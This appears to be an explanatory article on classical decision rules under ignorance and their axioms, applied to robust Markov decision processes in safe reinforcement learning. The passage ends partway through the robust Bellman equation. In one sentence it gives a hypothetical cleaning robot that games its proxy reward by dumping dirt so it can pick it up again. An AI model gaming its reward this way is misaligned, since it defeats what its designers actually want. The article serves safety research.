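# Classic decision rules under ignorance in safe reinforcement learning

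## Four rules for choosing without probabilities, and how a learning problem becomes a decision table

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field concerned with keeping such a program from doing damage when its designers have misjudged how the world responds to its actions, or have written down a reward that only roughly matches what they want. The designers can usually list some ways in which they might be wrong, but they can seldom say with any confidence how probable each one is.

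Statisticians and economists faced the same problem around 1950. They asked how to choose when the possibilities are known but their probabilities are not, and their debate centered on four rules: maximin, Hurwicz's weighted rule, minimax regret and Laplace's equal weighting. Several methods in safe reinforcement learning apply one of these rules to a much larger problem, though the rule is not always named.

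### Risk and ignorance

A bet on a fair die is a decision under risk because the bettor knows the probabilities but not which face will come up. The economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1921 that people also use the word "risk" for cases where no measurable probability exists, and in 1957 Luce and Raiffa divided decisions into those under certainty, risk and uncertainty. "Uncertainty" sounds as though it covers every case in which the chooser is not certain, including dice, so Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, prefers "ignorance". Economists often say "ambiguity" instead, a usage that dates from Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961.

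In a decision under ignorance, the chooser can list the possible states of nature but assigns no probabilities to them. A state of nature is one way the unknown part of the problem could be. For example, it may rain or stay dry, or a patient may have one disease or another. The econometrician Charles Manski describes the list as one of known unknowns (Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). It has to be complete, because none of the four rules, including the cautious ones, can account for a possibility missing from it.

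### The rules and their formulas

A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each state of nature. The entry u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in state s, and higher numbers are better.

The maximin rule scores each option by its worst payoff, min over s of u(a, s), and chooses the option with the highest score. John von Neumann had recommended it for games against an intelligent opponent. The statistician Abraham Wald applied it to "games against nature", where the other side has no aims, and gave it its standard statement in a 1950 book.

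Hurwicz's rule looks at both ends. It scores an option by

w × (worst payoff) + (1 − w) × (best payoff),

where w, the pessimism weight, is a number between 0 and 1 that the chooser fixes in advance. A weight of 1 gives maximin and a weight of 0 gives pure optimism. (Some authors attach their symbol to the best payoff instead, so formulas from different papers can look reversed.) The economist Leonid Hurwicz put the rule forward in February 1951, in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission. According to the essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz cared less about this particular average than about the whole class of rules that look only at the best and worst cases. One could, for example, let the weight change with the gap between them.

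Minimax regret starts from a different quantity. The regret of option a in state s is its shortfall from the best option available in that state:

regret(a, s) = (max over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s).

The rule chooses the option whose largest regret, over all states, is smallest. Leonard Savage introduced it in 1951.

Laplace's rule turns a decision under ignorance into a decision under risk by assuming that all n states are equally likely. It then chooses the option with the highest average, (1/n) × the sum of u(a, s) over s. The rule is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who supplied the underlying principle of indifference in 1774.

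The four rules each give a different choice on this small table. The three columns on the right show the scores for maximin, Hurwicz's rule with equal weights, and Laplace's rule.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Worst | Half worst, half best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **10** | 5 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
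| D | 1 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 6 | **6.5** |

Maximin selects A, whose payoff is 4 in every case. Hurwicz's rule selects B because of its single payoff of 20, and Laplace's rule selects D. Minimax regret starts by subtracting each entry from the best payoff in its column (20, 11, 11 and 4).

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
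| B | 0 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | **10** |
| D | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

C wins even though it is not the best option in any state, its worst payoff is half of A's, and its average is lower than B's and D's. Its only advantage is that it never falls more than 10 short of the best payoff for that state. The safe option, A, falls 16 short in state 1, which a chooser who minds missed opportunities will count as a serious loss.

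Under the Hurwicz rule, the choice changes only at a pessimism weight of 0.8, with B winning below it and A above it. C and D never win. D's two payoffs of 11 are lower than B's 20, and getting 11 twice doesn't help D because the rule counts only each option's best and worst payoffs.

In *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician John Milnor compared rules like these four by the axioms they satisfy (Milnor, 1951). No rule satisfies every axiom that looks reasonable, so none of the four is simply the right one.

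### Markov decision processes

The standard model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a table P of transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. The entry P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

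The word "state" now has two meanings. A state of an MDP is the program's situation at a given moment. A state of nature is a fact about which MDP the program is in, and that fact stays hidden.

A policy says which action to take in each situation. In its most general form it may depend on everything the program has seen so far, and it may name probabilities for several actions instead of a single one. The return is the sum of rewards along a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Since both the policy and the world may involve chance, one judges a policy by its expected return:

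R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

Grand-Clément gives a toy example with three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad one with probability 1 − p, and action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. A policy that reaches the good state with probability q on each trip therefore has an expected reward of q at every second step. Its expected return is qγ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74q when γ is 0.9.

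If the designers know p, this is an easy decision under risk, and action 1 is the better choice when p is above one half. If they do not know p, they work with an uncertainty set, the set of models that their method treats as possible. Here it might be a few values of p or an interval.

The reward can also be unknown. Designers train a system on a proxy reward, which may differ from what they want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dirt it picks up can earn more by emptying its dustbin onto the carpet and picking the dirt up again. Designers who suspect such a mismatch, but don't know exactly what it is, can use an uncertainty set of reward functions instead of transition models. The set contains every reward function that fits what they have said or shown about what they want.

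### The translation

With these pieces in place, a learning problem turns into a decision table.

| In the decision table | In the learning problem |
|---|---|
| Option (row) | Policy |
| State of nature (column) | One candidate transition model or reward function |
| Payoff | Expected return of that policy under that candidate |
| List of states | Uncertainty set |

Maximin now selects the policy π with the largest minimum of R(π, m) over all candidates m in the uncertainty set. The regret of π under m is the return of the best policy for m minus the return of π. Hurwicz's and Laplace's rules apply to R(π, m) in the same way.

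Take the toy example with two candidates, p = 0.2 and p = 0.9, and consider the two simplest policies.

| Policy | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.95 | 4.26 |
| Always action 2 | 3.79 | 0.47 |

Between these two actions, maximin selects action 1 because its worst-case value is 0.95, compared with 0.47 for the other. Minimax regret also selects action 1, whose largest regret is 2.84, compared with 3.79. Each entry is an average over many runs, so the only uncertainty left in the table is which model is true.

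Treating a learning problem this way fits the original theory, because Wald studied statistical decision functions, which are rules that map data to actions. Manski explains that Wald first evaluated such a rule in each state of nature by its mean result over repeated samples, and then compared states. A policy also maps observations to actions, but its actions influence what it observes next. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, explicitly applies the decision rules to machine learning, starting with an ice cream seller who must order a small, medium or large stock before knowing the weather. With equal weights on cold, warm and hot days, the medium order has the highest average profit, 400 dollars, while the large order has the smallest maximum regret, 200 dollars. Jiang then treats the weather columns as environments that a trained agent might face. The comparison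 of training environments returns to this match between decision rules and training methods.

The first of two remaining practical differences is the size of the table. With two actions and thirty states, there are more than a billion policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so nobody writes the table out. Algorithms have to find the chosen row without it, and much of the research on these methods is about when they can.

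The other concerns units. Within a single MDP, multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, and designers tend to pick the scale of a reward function without much thought. But the scale matters a lot in a table whose columns are different reward functions. Dividing the first column of the A to D table by ten changes the maximin choice from A to C and the minimax regret choice from C to D. Comparing returns across candidate reward functions therefore requires some reason to think that one unit of reward means the same under each, and the set of reward functions alone does not provide one.

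### Why the ignorance is only partial

Each column of a translated table contains probabilities. The candidate p = 0.2 is a claim about chances, and only the choice between 0.2 and 0.9 has no probability attached. In *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, Bäuerle and Rieder (2019) deliberately separate these two layers, applying caution to the unknown model and ordinary averaging to the randomness of the process. Without this separation, maximin would range over luck as well as models. It then could not distinguish between policies in the toy example, because any policy might land in the bad state on every trip and would therefore score 0.

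Ellsberg's urn example shows that where caution is applied can change the choice, even in tiny problems. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black, but would also rather win it for drawing black or yellow than for drawing red or yellow. No single probability of black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third.

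If the state of nature is the colour of the drawn ball, all four rules are indifferent in both choices. If the state is instead the composition of the urn, and the payoffs are expected winnings, maximin selects the same options that many people choose. In the first choice it selects red, which is worth 33 dollars under every composition, while black is worth anything from 0 to 67. In the second it selects "black or yellow", which is worth 67 dollars under every composition, while "red or yellow" may be worth only 33.

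Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this way of choosing its classic axiomatic form in 1989, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Fix a set C of probability distributions over the states. Compute an option's expected utility under each distribution in C, and score the option by the lowest figure:

score(f) = min over q in C of E_q[u(f)].

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an option leads, in each state, to a lottery with known odds. Similarly, a policy produces a lottery over possible runs under each candidate model. Let C contain every distribution over the candidate models, and let the utility of a run be its return. The expected return under any mixture of models is then a weighted average of the entries in the policy's row. A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the minimum over C equals the smallest entry in the row. Maximin over a table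 of expected returns therefore gives every policy the same score as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which makes their rule the exact counterpart for methods that plan for the worst model.

Their formula also allows partial caution, when C contains several distributions over the models but not all of them. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected return, and if that distribution is uniform, it is Laplace's rule. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) raises the idea of maximin policies against a restricted set of priors. The set is easy to define for a finite number of MDPs, but the paper reports no useful way to compute the policies for large problems.

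Bäuerle and Rieder reach the middle ground by another road. They start from a prior over models and allow nature to depart from it at a price that grows with the distance. Their formulas concern costs; for returns, the score of a policy is

−(1/θ) × ln( E[ e^(−θR) ] ),

where the expectation runs over the prior and θ sets how much the chooser dislikes not knowing the model. As θ shrinks toward zero the score becomes the plain average, and as θ grows it approaches the worst case. In the A to D table, with equal prior weights, D wins until θ reaches about 0.29 and A wins from there on. One parameter thus leads from Laplace's choice to Wald's without passing through B or C.

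The ignorance is also partial in a second sense, because data help determine which states are on the list. Suppose designers have watched action 1 ten times and it reached the good state six times. A standard 95 per cent interval for p runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, and action 2 is still better at the low end. After 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval has shrunk to between 0.57 and 0.63. Action 1 is now better for every value of p in the interval, so all four rules choose it. Manski points out that a state space is subjective but not arbitrary, since people build it from theory and evidence. However, this approach brings back a probability, because someone chose a 95 per cent interval over a 99 per cent one, and a maximin guarantee covers only the values of p inside the chosen interval.

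### Policies that toss a coin

The tables so far offered only fixed options. A policy may also randomize, and this can change the answer. In the toy example, a policy that tosses a fair coin between the two actions on every trip reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. Its expected return is 2.37 under both candidates, so its worst case is far better than the 0.95 that "always action 1" could guarantee. Minimax regret randomizes as well, but with a tilt, giving action 1 a probability of four sevenths. (A policy with a memory can do better than any fixed coin, because the places it lands in are evidence about p.)

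Mixing does not always improve the maximin guarantee. In the A to D table, no option yields more than 4 in state 4, so no mixture can guarantee more than A does, and A remains the maximin choice. Mixing does change the minimax regret choice in the same table. Choosing between B and D with a fair coin has a largest expected regret of 9.5, below C's 10. The best mixture chooses B with probability 19/30 and D with probability 11/30, which lowers the largest expected regret to about 7 and does not use C.

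Manski finds the same contrast in medicine, where a planner can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Suppose treatment A yields a benefit between 4 and 6, and treatment B between 2 and 10. Maximin gives everyone A, because both treatments might yield their lowest benefit, and splitting the population would not help in that case. Minimax regret gives B to 60 per cent of the population, which limits the largest regret to 2.4, compared with 6 if everyone received A and 4 if everyone received B.

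The benefit of choosing by coin toss is open to argument. The calculation averages over the toss within each state of nature, which is sound as long as the state does not depend on the result. An adversary who could see the result and then pick the model would undo the benefit. Someone who draws option B and meets state 2 also still gets nothing. Planners who split a population between the options get a mix of outcomes, whereas a program that runs once gets only one draw. Grand-Clément adds a practical objection from health care, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A randomized policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to the practitioners who would have to use it.

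## The axioms each rule breaks

Milnor treated a decision rule as a way of ranking the rows of a table, and asked which changes to the table should leave the ranking unchanged. His memorandum became a chapter of *Decision Processes* in 1954, and economists usually cite that version. *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates Milnor's axioms formally, and *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) states most of them in plain words.

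| Axiom | What it requires | Broken by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all options, ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive | None |
| Symmetry | Relabelling options or states changes nothing | None |
| Weak dominance | An option that is better in every state ranks higher | None |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in payoffs do not cause sudden reversals of a clear ranking | None |
| Linearity | Multiplying all payoffs by one positive number, or adding one number to all of them, changes nothing | None |
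| Independence of added options | Adding an option does not change how the old options rank | Minimax regret |
| Invariance to state bonuses | Adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state changes nothing | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Invariance to split states | Dividing a state into identical copies changes nothing | Laplace |
| Preference for mixing | A half-and-half mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Hurwicz |

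"Hurwicz" here means the rule with a pessimism weight below 1, since at 1 it is maximin. Cordone's lecture slides *Decision-making under ignorance* (University of Milan, 2024) give the same results for added options, state bonuses and split states. The slides leave out mixing, but that row follows from simple arithmetic.

### Splitting a state in two

The rows of the A to D table were A (4, 4, 4, 4), B (20, 0, 0, 0), C (10, 3, 3, 2) and D (1, 11, 11, 3). Every option has the same payoff in state 2 as in state 3. If the designers list these two states as one, the rows shorten to A (4, 4, 4), B (20, 0, 0), C (10, 3, 2) and D (1, 11, 3). The averages are then 4, 6.67, 5 and 5, so the choice under Laplace's rule changes from D to B.

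Nobody has learned anything new about the world. D was ahead only because its payoff of 11 was counted twice. The other three rules depend only on extreme payoffs or regrets, which a duplicate column doesn't change.

This weakness matters in practice because the list of states in a learning problem is often a grid of values that someone chose for an unknown quantity. In the toy example with candidates p = 0.2 and p = 0.9, Laplace's rule uses the average p of 0.55 and favours action 1. Adding the candidate p = 0.21, which would take thousands of trials to tell apart from 0.2, lowers the average to 0.44, and the rule then favours action 2. Maximin still favours action 1 because the lowest p remains 0.2.

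### State bonuses and the sure-thing principle

Suppose every option pays 20 more in states 2 and 3, and 5 more in state 4.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Worst | Half worst, half best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 24 | 24 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| C | 10 | 23 | 23 | 7 | **7** | 15 |
| D | 1 | 31 | 31 | 8 | 1 | **16** |

With the bonus, maximin's choice changes from A to C, and the choice under Hurwicz's rule with equal weights changes from B to D. Yet the chooser gets the bonus whichever option they pick, so the differences between the options in each state stay the same. The ranking under Laplace's rule doesn't change because every average rises by 11.25. The ranking under minimax regret doesn't change either, because the best payoff in each column rises by the same amount as the others.

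Penalties have the same effect. Subtracting 100 from every payoff in state 1 of the original table changes the four options' payoffs there to −96, −80, −90 and −99. No payoff elsewhere is below zero, so maximin now compares the options on state 1 alone and picks B, whose payoff is zero in every other state. In a learning problem, a single candidate model under which every policy does badly can likewise determine which policy maximin picks.

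Puppe and Schlag found that Milnor's axioms do not require a chooser to focus on a state that is bad whichever option they pick. They consider two options, (0, 20) and (1, 10), where the payoff is never above 1 in state 1 and never below 10 in state 2. Maximin picks the second option, which gains 1 in the bad state and gives up 10 in the good one. But a rule that ignores the bad state and applies maximin only to the good states also satisfies all the axioms that normally single out maximin. Those axioms single it out only when the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap.

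Invariance to state bonuses is related to the sure-thing principle in Savage's 1954 theory. Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew that one party would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the other would, so he should buy now. Under one of the formal postulates Savage drew from this principle, if two options have the same payoff in some state, replacing it with another shared payoff must not change how the options rank.

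A ranking that is invariant to state bonuses also satisfies Savage's postulate, because changing a payoff that two options share from x to y is the same as giving both a bonus of y − x in that state. Bäuerle and Rieder's exponential score shows that the reverse does not hold, since it satisfies the postulate but is not invariant to state bonuses. It averages e^(−θR) over the models, so a payoff that two policies share under one model adds the same term to both averages and doesn't affect which policy ranks higher. But a bonus to both policies under one model multiplies that model's terms by a constant, which changes the model's weight in the comparison.

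The common choices in Ellsberg's urn break this postulate, and maximin over the urn's compositions makes the same choices. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay $100 if the ball is yellow, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". In the table of compositions, this change is a state bonus worth $67 if the urn has no black balls and nothing if it has no yellow ones. Anyone who stands by the common choices will not consider maximin's violation an error.

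Puppe and Schlag think that invariance to state bonuses has little intuitive appeal. In their account of minimax regret, they replace it with a condition about mixing every option with the same background risk, as Herman Chernoff did in 1954. One can read this condition as requiring that it not matter whether the choice comes before or after the background risk resolves. This brings it close to dynamic consistency, which the section on robust Markov decision processes covers.

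### Options that nobody chooses

An option's regret depends on the best payoff in each column, which may come from another option. With all four options available, minimax regret selects C. Deleting B lowers the best payoff in state 1 from 20 to 10. The largest regrets are then 7 for A, 8 for C and 9 for D, so the choice changes from C to A. Deleting D instead of B changes the choice from C to B, whose largest regret drops from 11 to 4.

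In one of Cordone's examples, adding a fifth option moves one of the original four from joint last place to first, while the new option ties for last.

Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker axiom, which Puppe and Schlag use to characterize it. Adding an option does not change the ranking of the old ones if, in each state, some old option already has at least as high a payoff. For example, if an option with payoffs (12, 9, 9, 4) were added to A, B, C and D, it would rank first with a largest regret of 8, but the other four would keep their order. B and D have more influence on the ranking because only B offers 20 in state 1 and only D offers 11 in states 2 and 3.

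Manski does not see the violation as a defect, because a person chooses from one actual set of options and need not be consistent with what they would have chosen from another. On this view, any rule that respects dominance is rational, and maximizing expected utility has no special status. The argument works best when the options are given rather than drawn up by the designers, who can change which sensible policy the rule selects by adding a reckless policy they don't intend to use.

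With two options and two states, minimax regret always agrees with Laplace's rule, and Milnor's axioms explain why. For example, subtracting 6 from both payoffs in state 1 and 2 from both payoffs in state 2 turns the options (10, 2) and (6, 6) into (4, 0) and (0, 4), which must tie by symmetry. If adding the same amount to both options' payoffs in one state doesn't change a rule's ranking, the rule must also rank the original options equally, as Laplace's rule does because their average payoffs are the same.

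If added options never change a ranking, the argument extends to tables of any size. Only Laplace's rule then satisfies ordering, symmetry, weak dominance, independence of added options and invariance to state bonuses, a result Maskin reports as one of Milnor's theorems. But Laplace's rule breaks invariance to split states, so no rule can satisfy every axiom in the table.

### Two versions of the mixing axiom

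Hurwicz's rule with equal weights can rank a fair coin toss between two options below both of them. It scores the options (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) at 5 each, but a toss between them has expected payoffs (5, 5, 0) and scores only 2.5. The same happens in the A to D table, where C and D tie at 6. A coin toss between them has expected payoffs (5.5, 7, 7, 2.5). Its worst payoff is higher than that of either option, but its best payoff is 7, down from 10 or 11, so it scores 4.75.

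In the three-state example, Hurwicz's rule ranks the mixture below the options it mixes for any pessimism weight below 1, because mixing halves the best payoff and leaves the worst at 0. Without the third state, the options are (10, 0) and (0, 10) and their mixture is (5, 5), which the rule ranks lower only if the pessimism weight is below one half.

The same three-state pattern leads from preference for mixing to maximin. If a rule depends only on the best and worst payoffs, the mixture (5, 5, 0) must be at least as good as (10, 0, 0), even though the worst payoff is the same and the best has fallen from 10 to 5. Repeating the step lowers the best payoff to 2.5, then 1.25, and so on toward zero, without ever making the option worse. By continuity, an option that pays nothing in every state is then as good as (10, 0, 0). The rule therefore ranks options by their worst payoff alone.

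Some textbooks and course notes use a stronger mixing axiom under the same or a similar name. The version in the notes *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them. Maximin breaks this axiom because it scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0 each, but a coin toss between them at 5. Minimax regret breaks it on the same example, because the coin toss lowers the largest regret from 10 to 5. Laplace's rule satisfies both versions, since averaging and mixing give the same result in either order. A table that marks maximin as failing a mixing axiom may therefore be correct, but for a different axiom from Milnor's.

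### Why only the best and worst cases count

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule both ignore every outcome between the best and the worst. At the end of 1951, Hurwicz proved that anyone who accepts a few mild conditions must do the same. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, the economist Kenneth Arrow later helped tidy up the proof. Their joint version, *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, dates from 1972, although its online edition is dated 2011.

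The blog post gives a simplified version with four conditions on the chooser's preferences:

1. Every option is as good as itself, and preferences are transitive.
2. An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall.
3. Shuffling an option's payoffs among the states makes it neither better nor worse.
4. Merging two states does not change how two options rank if neither option distinguishes between those states.

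These axioms imply that any two options with the same worst payoff and the same best payoff are equally good. For example, B, with payoffs (20, 0, 0, 0), is as good as (0, 20, 20, 20). Within each option, states 2, 3 and 4 have the same payoff, so the chooser can merge them. The options become (20, 0) and (0, 20), which differ only by a shuffle and are therefore equally good. Splitting the merged state again does not change this. Another shuffle turns (0, 20, 20, 20) into (20, 20, 20, 0), so B is as good as that option too.

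So B, which yields 20 in one state out of four, ties with (20, 20, 20, 0), which yields 20 in three. Any option of the form (20, x, y, 0), with x and y between 0 and 20, is at least as good as B and no better than (20, 20, 20, 0), so it ties with both.

A chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities of the four states cannot rule out that the three favourable ones are a single possibility described in unusual detail. Condition 4 allows for this possibility, though the result sounds absurd to anyone who thinks of the four states as roughly equally likely. Laplace's rule avoids the theorem by rejecting condition 4. Minimax regret avoids it because its ranking of options depends on what else is available, while the proof assumes a single ranking that does not. Maskin's statement of the theorem makes this assumption explicit.

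*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) proves a similar result for choosers who know which outcomes each option might have, but have no list of states linking one option's outcomes to another's. Suppose one option can yield 4 or 2 and another 3 or 1. With states, the first might be better in every state, yielding 4 when the second yields 3 and 2 when the second yields 1. Without them, the first might yield 2 when the second yields 3. Two conditions then imply that only each option's best and worst outcomes matter. One concerns consistency when options are removed. The other concerns adding the same possible outcome to two options when every outcome of one was better than every outcome of the other.

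### Weak and strong dominance

All four rules satisfy weak dominance, which applies only when one option is better in every state. Strong dominance asks for more. An option that is at least as good in every state, and better in at least one, must rank strictly higher. (Milnor called the weaker condition "strong domination", which can confuse readers who move between papers. The names here follow Gustafsson, who calls the logically stronger principle the strong one.)

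We can extend the A to D table with an option C⁺ that pays (10, 10, 10, 2). It matches C in states 1 and 4 and pays 7 more in states 2 and 3. Maximin scores both at 2, and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights scores both at 6. Minimax regret gives both a largest regret of 10, which occurs in state 1, where they pay the same. Only Laplace's rule ranks C⁺ higher, with an average of 8 against 4.5 for C. The other three rules don't recommend C over C⁺, but they allow the chooser to take C.

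An obvious repair is to give the middle payoffs some weight. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion (2020)*, a sequel to the post on Hurwicz's theorem, sorts each option's payoffs from worst to best and scores the option by a weighted sum, with a fixed weight for each position. As long as no weight is zero, raising any payoff raises the score, so the rule satisfies strong dominance. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and Laplace's rule are special cases.

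The post's argument for the family does not quite work. One of its axioms requires that if a ties with b, and a′ ties with b′, then a + a′ ties with b + b′. The shuffling condition makes (0, 1) tie with (1, 0), and (0, 1) ties with itself. Adding these pairs makes (0, 2) tie with (1, 1). A rule in the family can satisfy this only if it gives the best and worst payoffs equal weight. Together, the axioms therefore support Laplace's rule rather than the wider family.

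### Gustafsson's impossibility proof

Gustafsson showed that no rule can satisfy transitivity, independence of added options, invariance to split states, strong dominance and a modest form of symmetry all at once. Under this form of symmetry, two options are equally good if they are the only ones available and differ only in that the payoffs of two states are swapped.

The proof needs only three options and payoffs of 1 and 2. It starts with X = (2, 1) and Y = (1, 2).

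1. X and Y differ only by a swap of two states, so by symmetry they tie.
2. Split state 2 into two identical copies. X becomes (2, 1, 1) and Y becomes (1, 2, 2). By invariance to split states, they still tie.
3. Add a new option, Z = (2, 2, 1). By independence of added options, X and Y still tie.
4. Now consider Y and Z without X. Swapping states 1 and 3 turns (1, 2, 2) into (2, 2, 1), so by symmetry Y and Z tie.
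5. Put X back. By independence of added options, Y and Z still tie.
6. X ties with Y, and Y ties with Z, so by transitivity X ties with Z.

But Z yields as much as X in states 1 and 3 and more in state 2, so strong dominance requires Z to rank above X. This contradicts step 6.

Laplace's rule departs from the argument at step 2, where the average payoffs become 4/3 for X and 5/3 for Y. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule follow all six steps and leave X and Z tied, because all three options have a worst payoff of 1 and a best payoff of 2. Minimax regret also produces a tie, because each option has a largest regret of 1. It therefore breaks strong dominance in this example, although its better-known fault concerns added options.

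Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks ties by comparing second-worst payoffs, then third-worst, and so on. It satisfies strong dominance, but step 2 of the proof doesn't hold for it because the split changes how it ranks X and Y. They tie before the split. Afterwards, their sorted payoffs are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2, so leximin ranks Y higher.

A designer could instead keep maximin and discard any winning option that another option dominates. In the table with X, Y and Z, this removes X. The resulting ranking is not transitive, because X still ties with Y, and Y with Z, but Z now beats X. That may be a minor drawback for a program that only has to pick an acceptable option from one table.

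Gustafsson argues that the symmetry condition does not assume equal probabilities, since maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all satisfy it and none of them treats states as equally likely in general. It might seem to assume them, because a person who thought state 1 more likely than state 2 would prefer X to Y.

### Binmore against Laplace

The proof is Gustafsson's answer to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who considers sensitivity to split states a fatal flaw in Laplace's rule. Binmore asks why someone completely ignorant about the states should accept that two copies of a state are separate possibilities with equal probabilities. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), he lists invariance to split states as an indispensable axiom, along with ordering, symmetry, weak dominance and independence of added options.

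Gustafsson replies that it is unfair to single out Laplace's rule for being sensitive to how one divides up the states. Binmore's list of conditions becomes inconsistent if strong dominance replaces weak dominance, so if the other conditions are as compelling as they look, every acceptable rule must be sensitive in this way.

The reply depends on that replacement. With weak dominance, Binmore's list is consistent, and both maximin and Hurwicz's rule satisfy all of it. Gustafsson argues that the same reason supports both forms of dominance: the better option has some advantage and no disadvantage. This is hard to reject for C⁺ and C. But Binmore could accept an occasional tie between such options as less serious than a ranking that changes whenever someone lists the states differently.

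In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz notes that philosophers have also challenged other conditions in the proof. Lara Buchak has argued that people who dislike risk need not obey strong dominance, and Amartya Sen that polite people need not obey independence of added options. A polite guest may decline the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. Schwarz adds that these exceptions do not remove the problem, because even someone who cares only about their own immediate pleasure, and has no views about risk or manners, cannot satisfy all five conditions.

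If rankings must depend on how one divides the states, Laplace's rule needs a division that is not arbitrary. Gustafsson suggests counting two states as distinct if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. This test includes all possible options because, if it included only the available ones, adding an option could create new states, and the rule would violate independence of added options. Gustafsson admits that including them all would probably create a huge number of states.

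Schwarz has a more damaging objection. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. A raven can be non-black in more ways than it can be black, and for any two of those ways, a bet could distinguish them. Gustafsson's division therefore seems to produce more states in which the next raven is not black than states in which it is, so following Laplace's rule would mean betting against black.

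Schwarz also criticizes maximin, using an example in which you find a discarded plastic bag in a park. A companion who knows no more about the bag than you do offers you a million pounds, unless it contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials written on it in green ink, in which case you pay a penny. Under maximin, you should refuse, because accepting could lose you a penny and refusing loses you nothing. Schwarz doubts that people ever face choices in which they cannot assign even vague probabilities, and thinks the main use of studying such choices is to show how badly people would choose without probabilities.

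The version of Laplace's rule that Schwarz finds most promising uses the philosopher Roger White's idea that two states should get equal probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. After someone has seen 1,000 black ravens, the evidence is not neutral about the color of the next one, so the rule no longer recommends the foolish bet. But to apply this version, a chooser must first decide what the evidence supports, and so is no longer choosing under ignorance.

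## Robust Markov decision processes: maximin over transition models

A robust MDP applies maximin to unknown transition probabilities. Given an uncertainty set U of transition models, the designers look for the policy π that maximizes

min over P in U of R(π, P).

This minimum is the smallest entry in the policy's row of the decision table.

The idea dates from 1973, and researchers often describe it as a game in which a decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the worst model for that policy. The adversary is only a way of describing the minimum, and the method doesn't assume that the world is hostile. Grand-Clément writes of a "maxmin" problem and compares it to a two-player game. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) make the link to decision theory explicit in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, where they choose medical treatments by what they call a maximin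 criterion and cite Gilboa and Schmeidler for it.

Designers often build the set by estimating the transition probabilities from data and including every model within some distance of the estimate. If this procedure produces a set that contains the true model 95 per cent of the time, the chosen policy's expected return is at least its computed worst case with a probability of at least 95 per cent, because the worst case is the minimum over all models in the set.

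### The robust Bellman equation

Algorithms avoid listing every policy by working with values. The value v(s) is the highest expected return available from state s. When the designers know the model P, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ].

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An algorithm can start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

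The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over a of min over P in U of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′) ].

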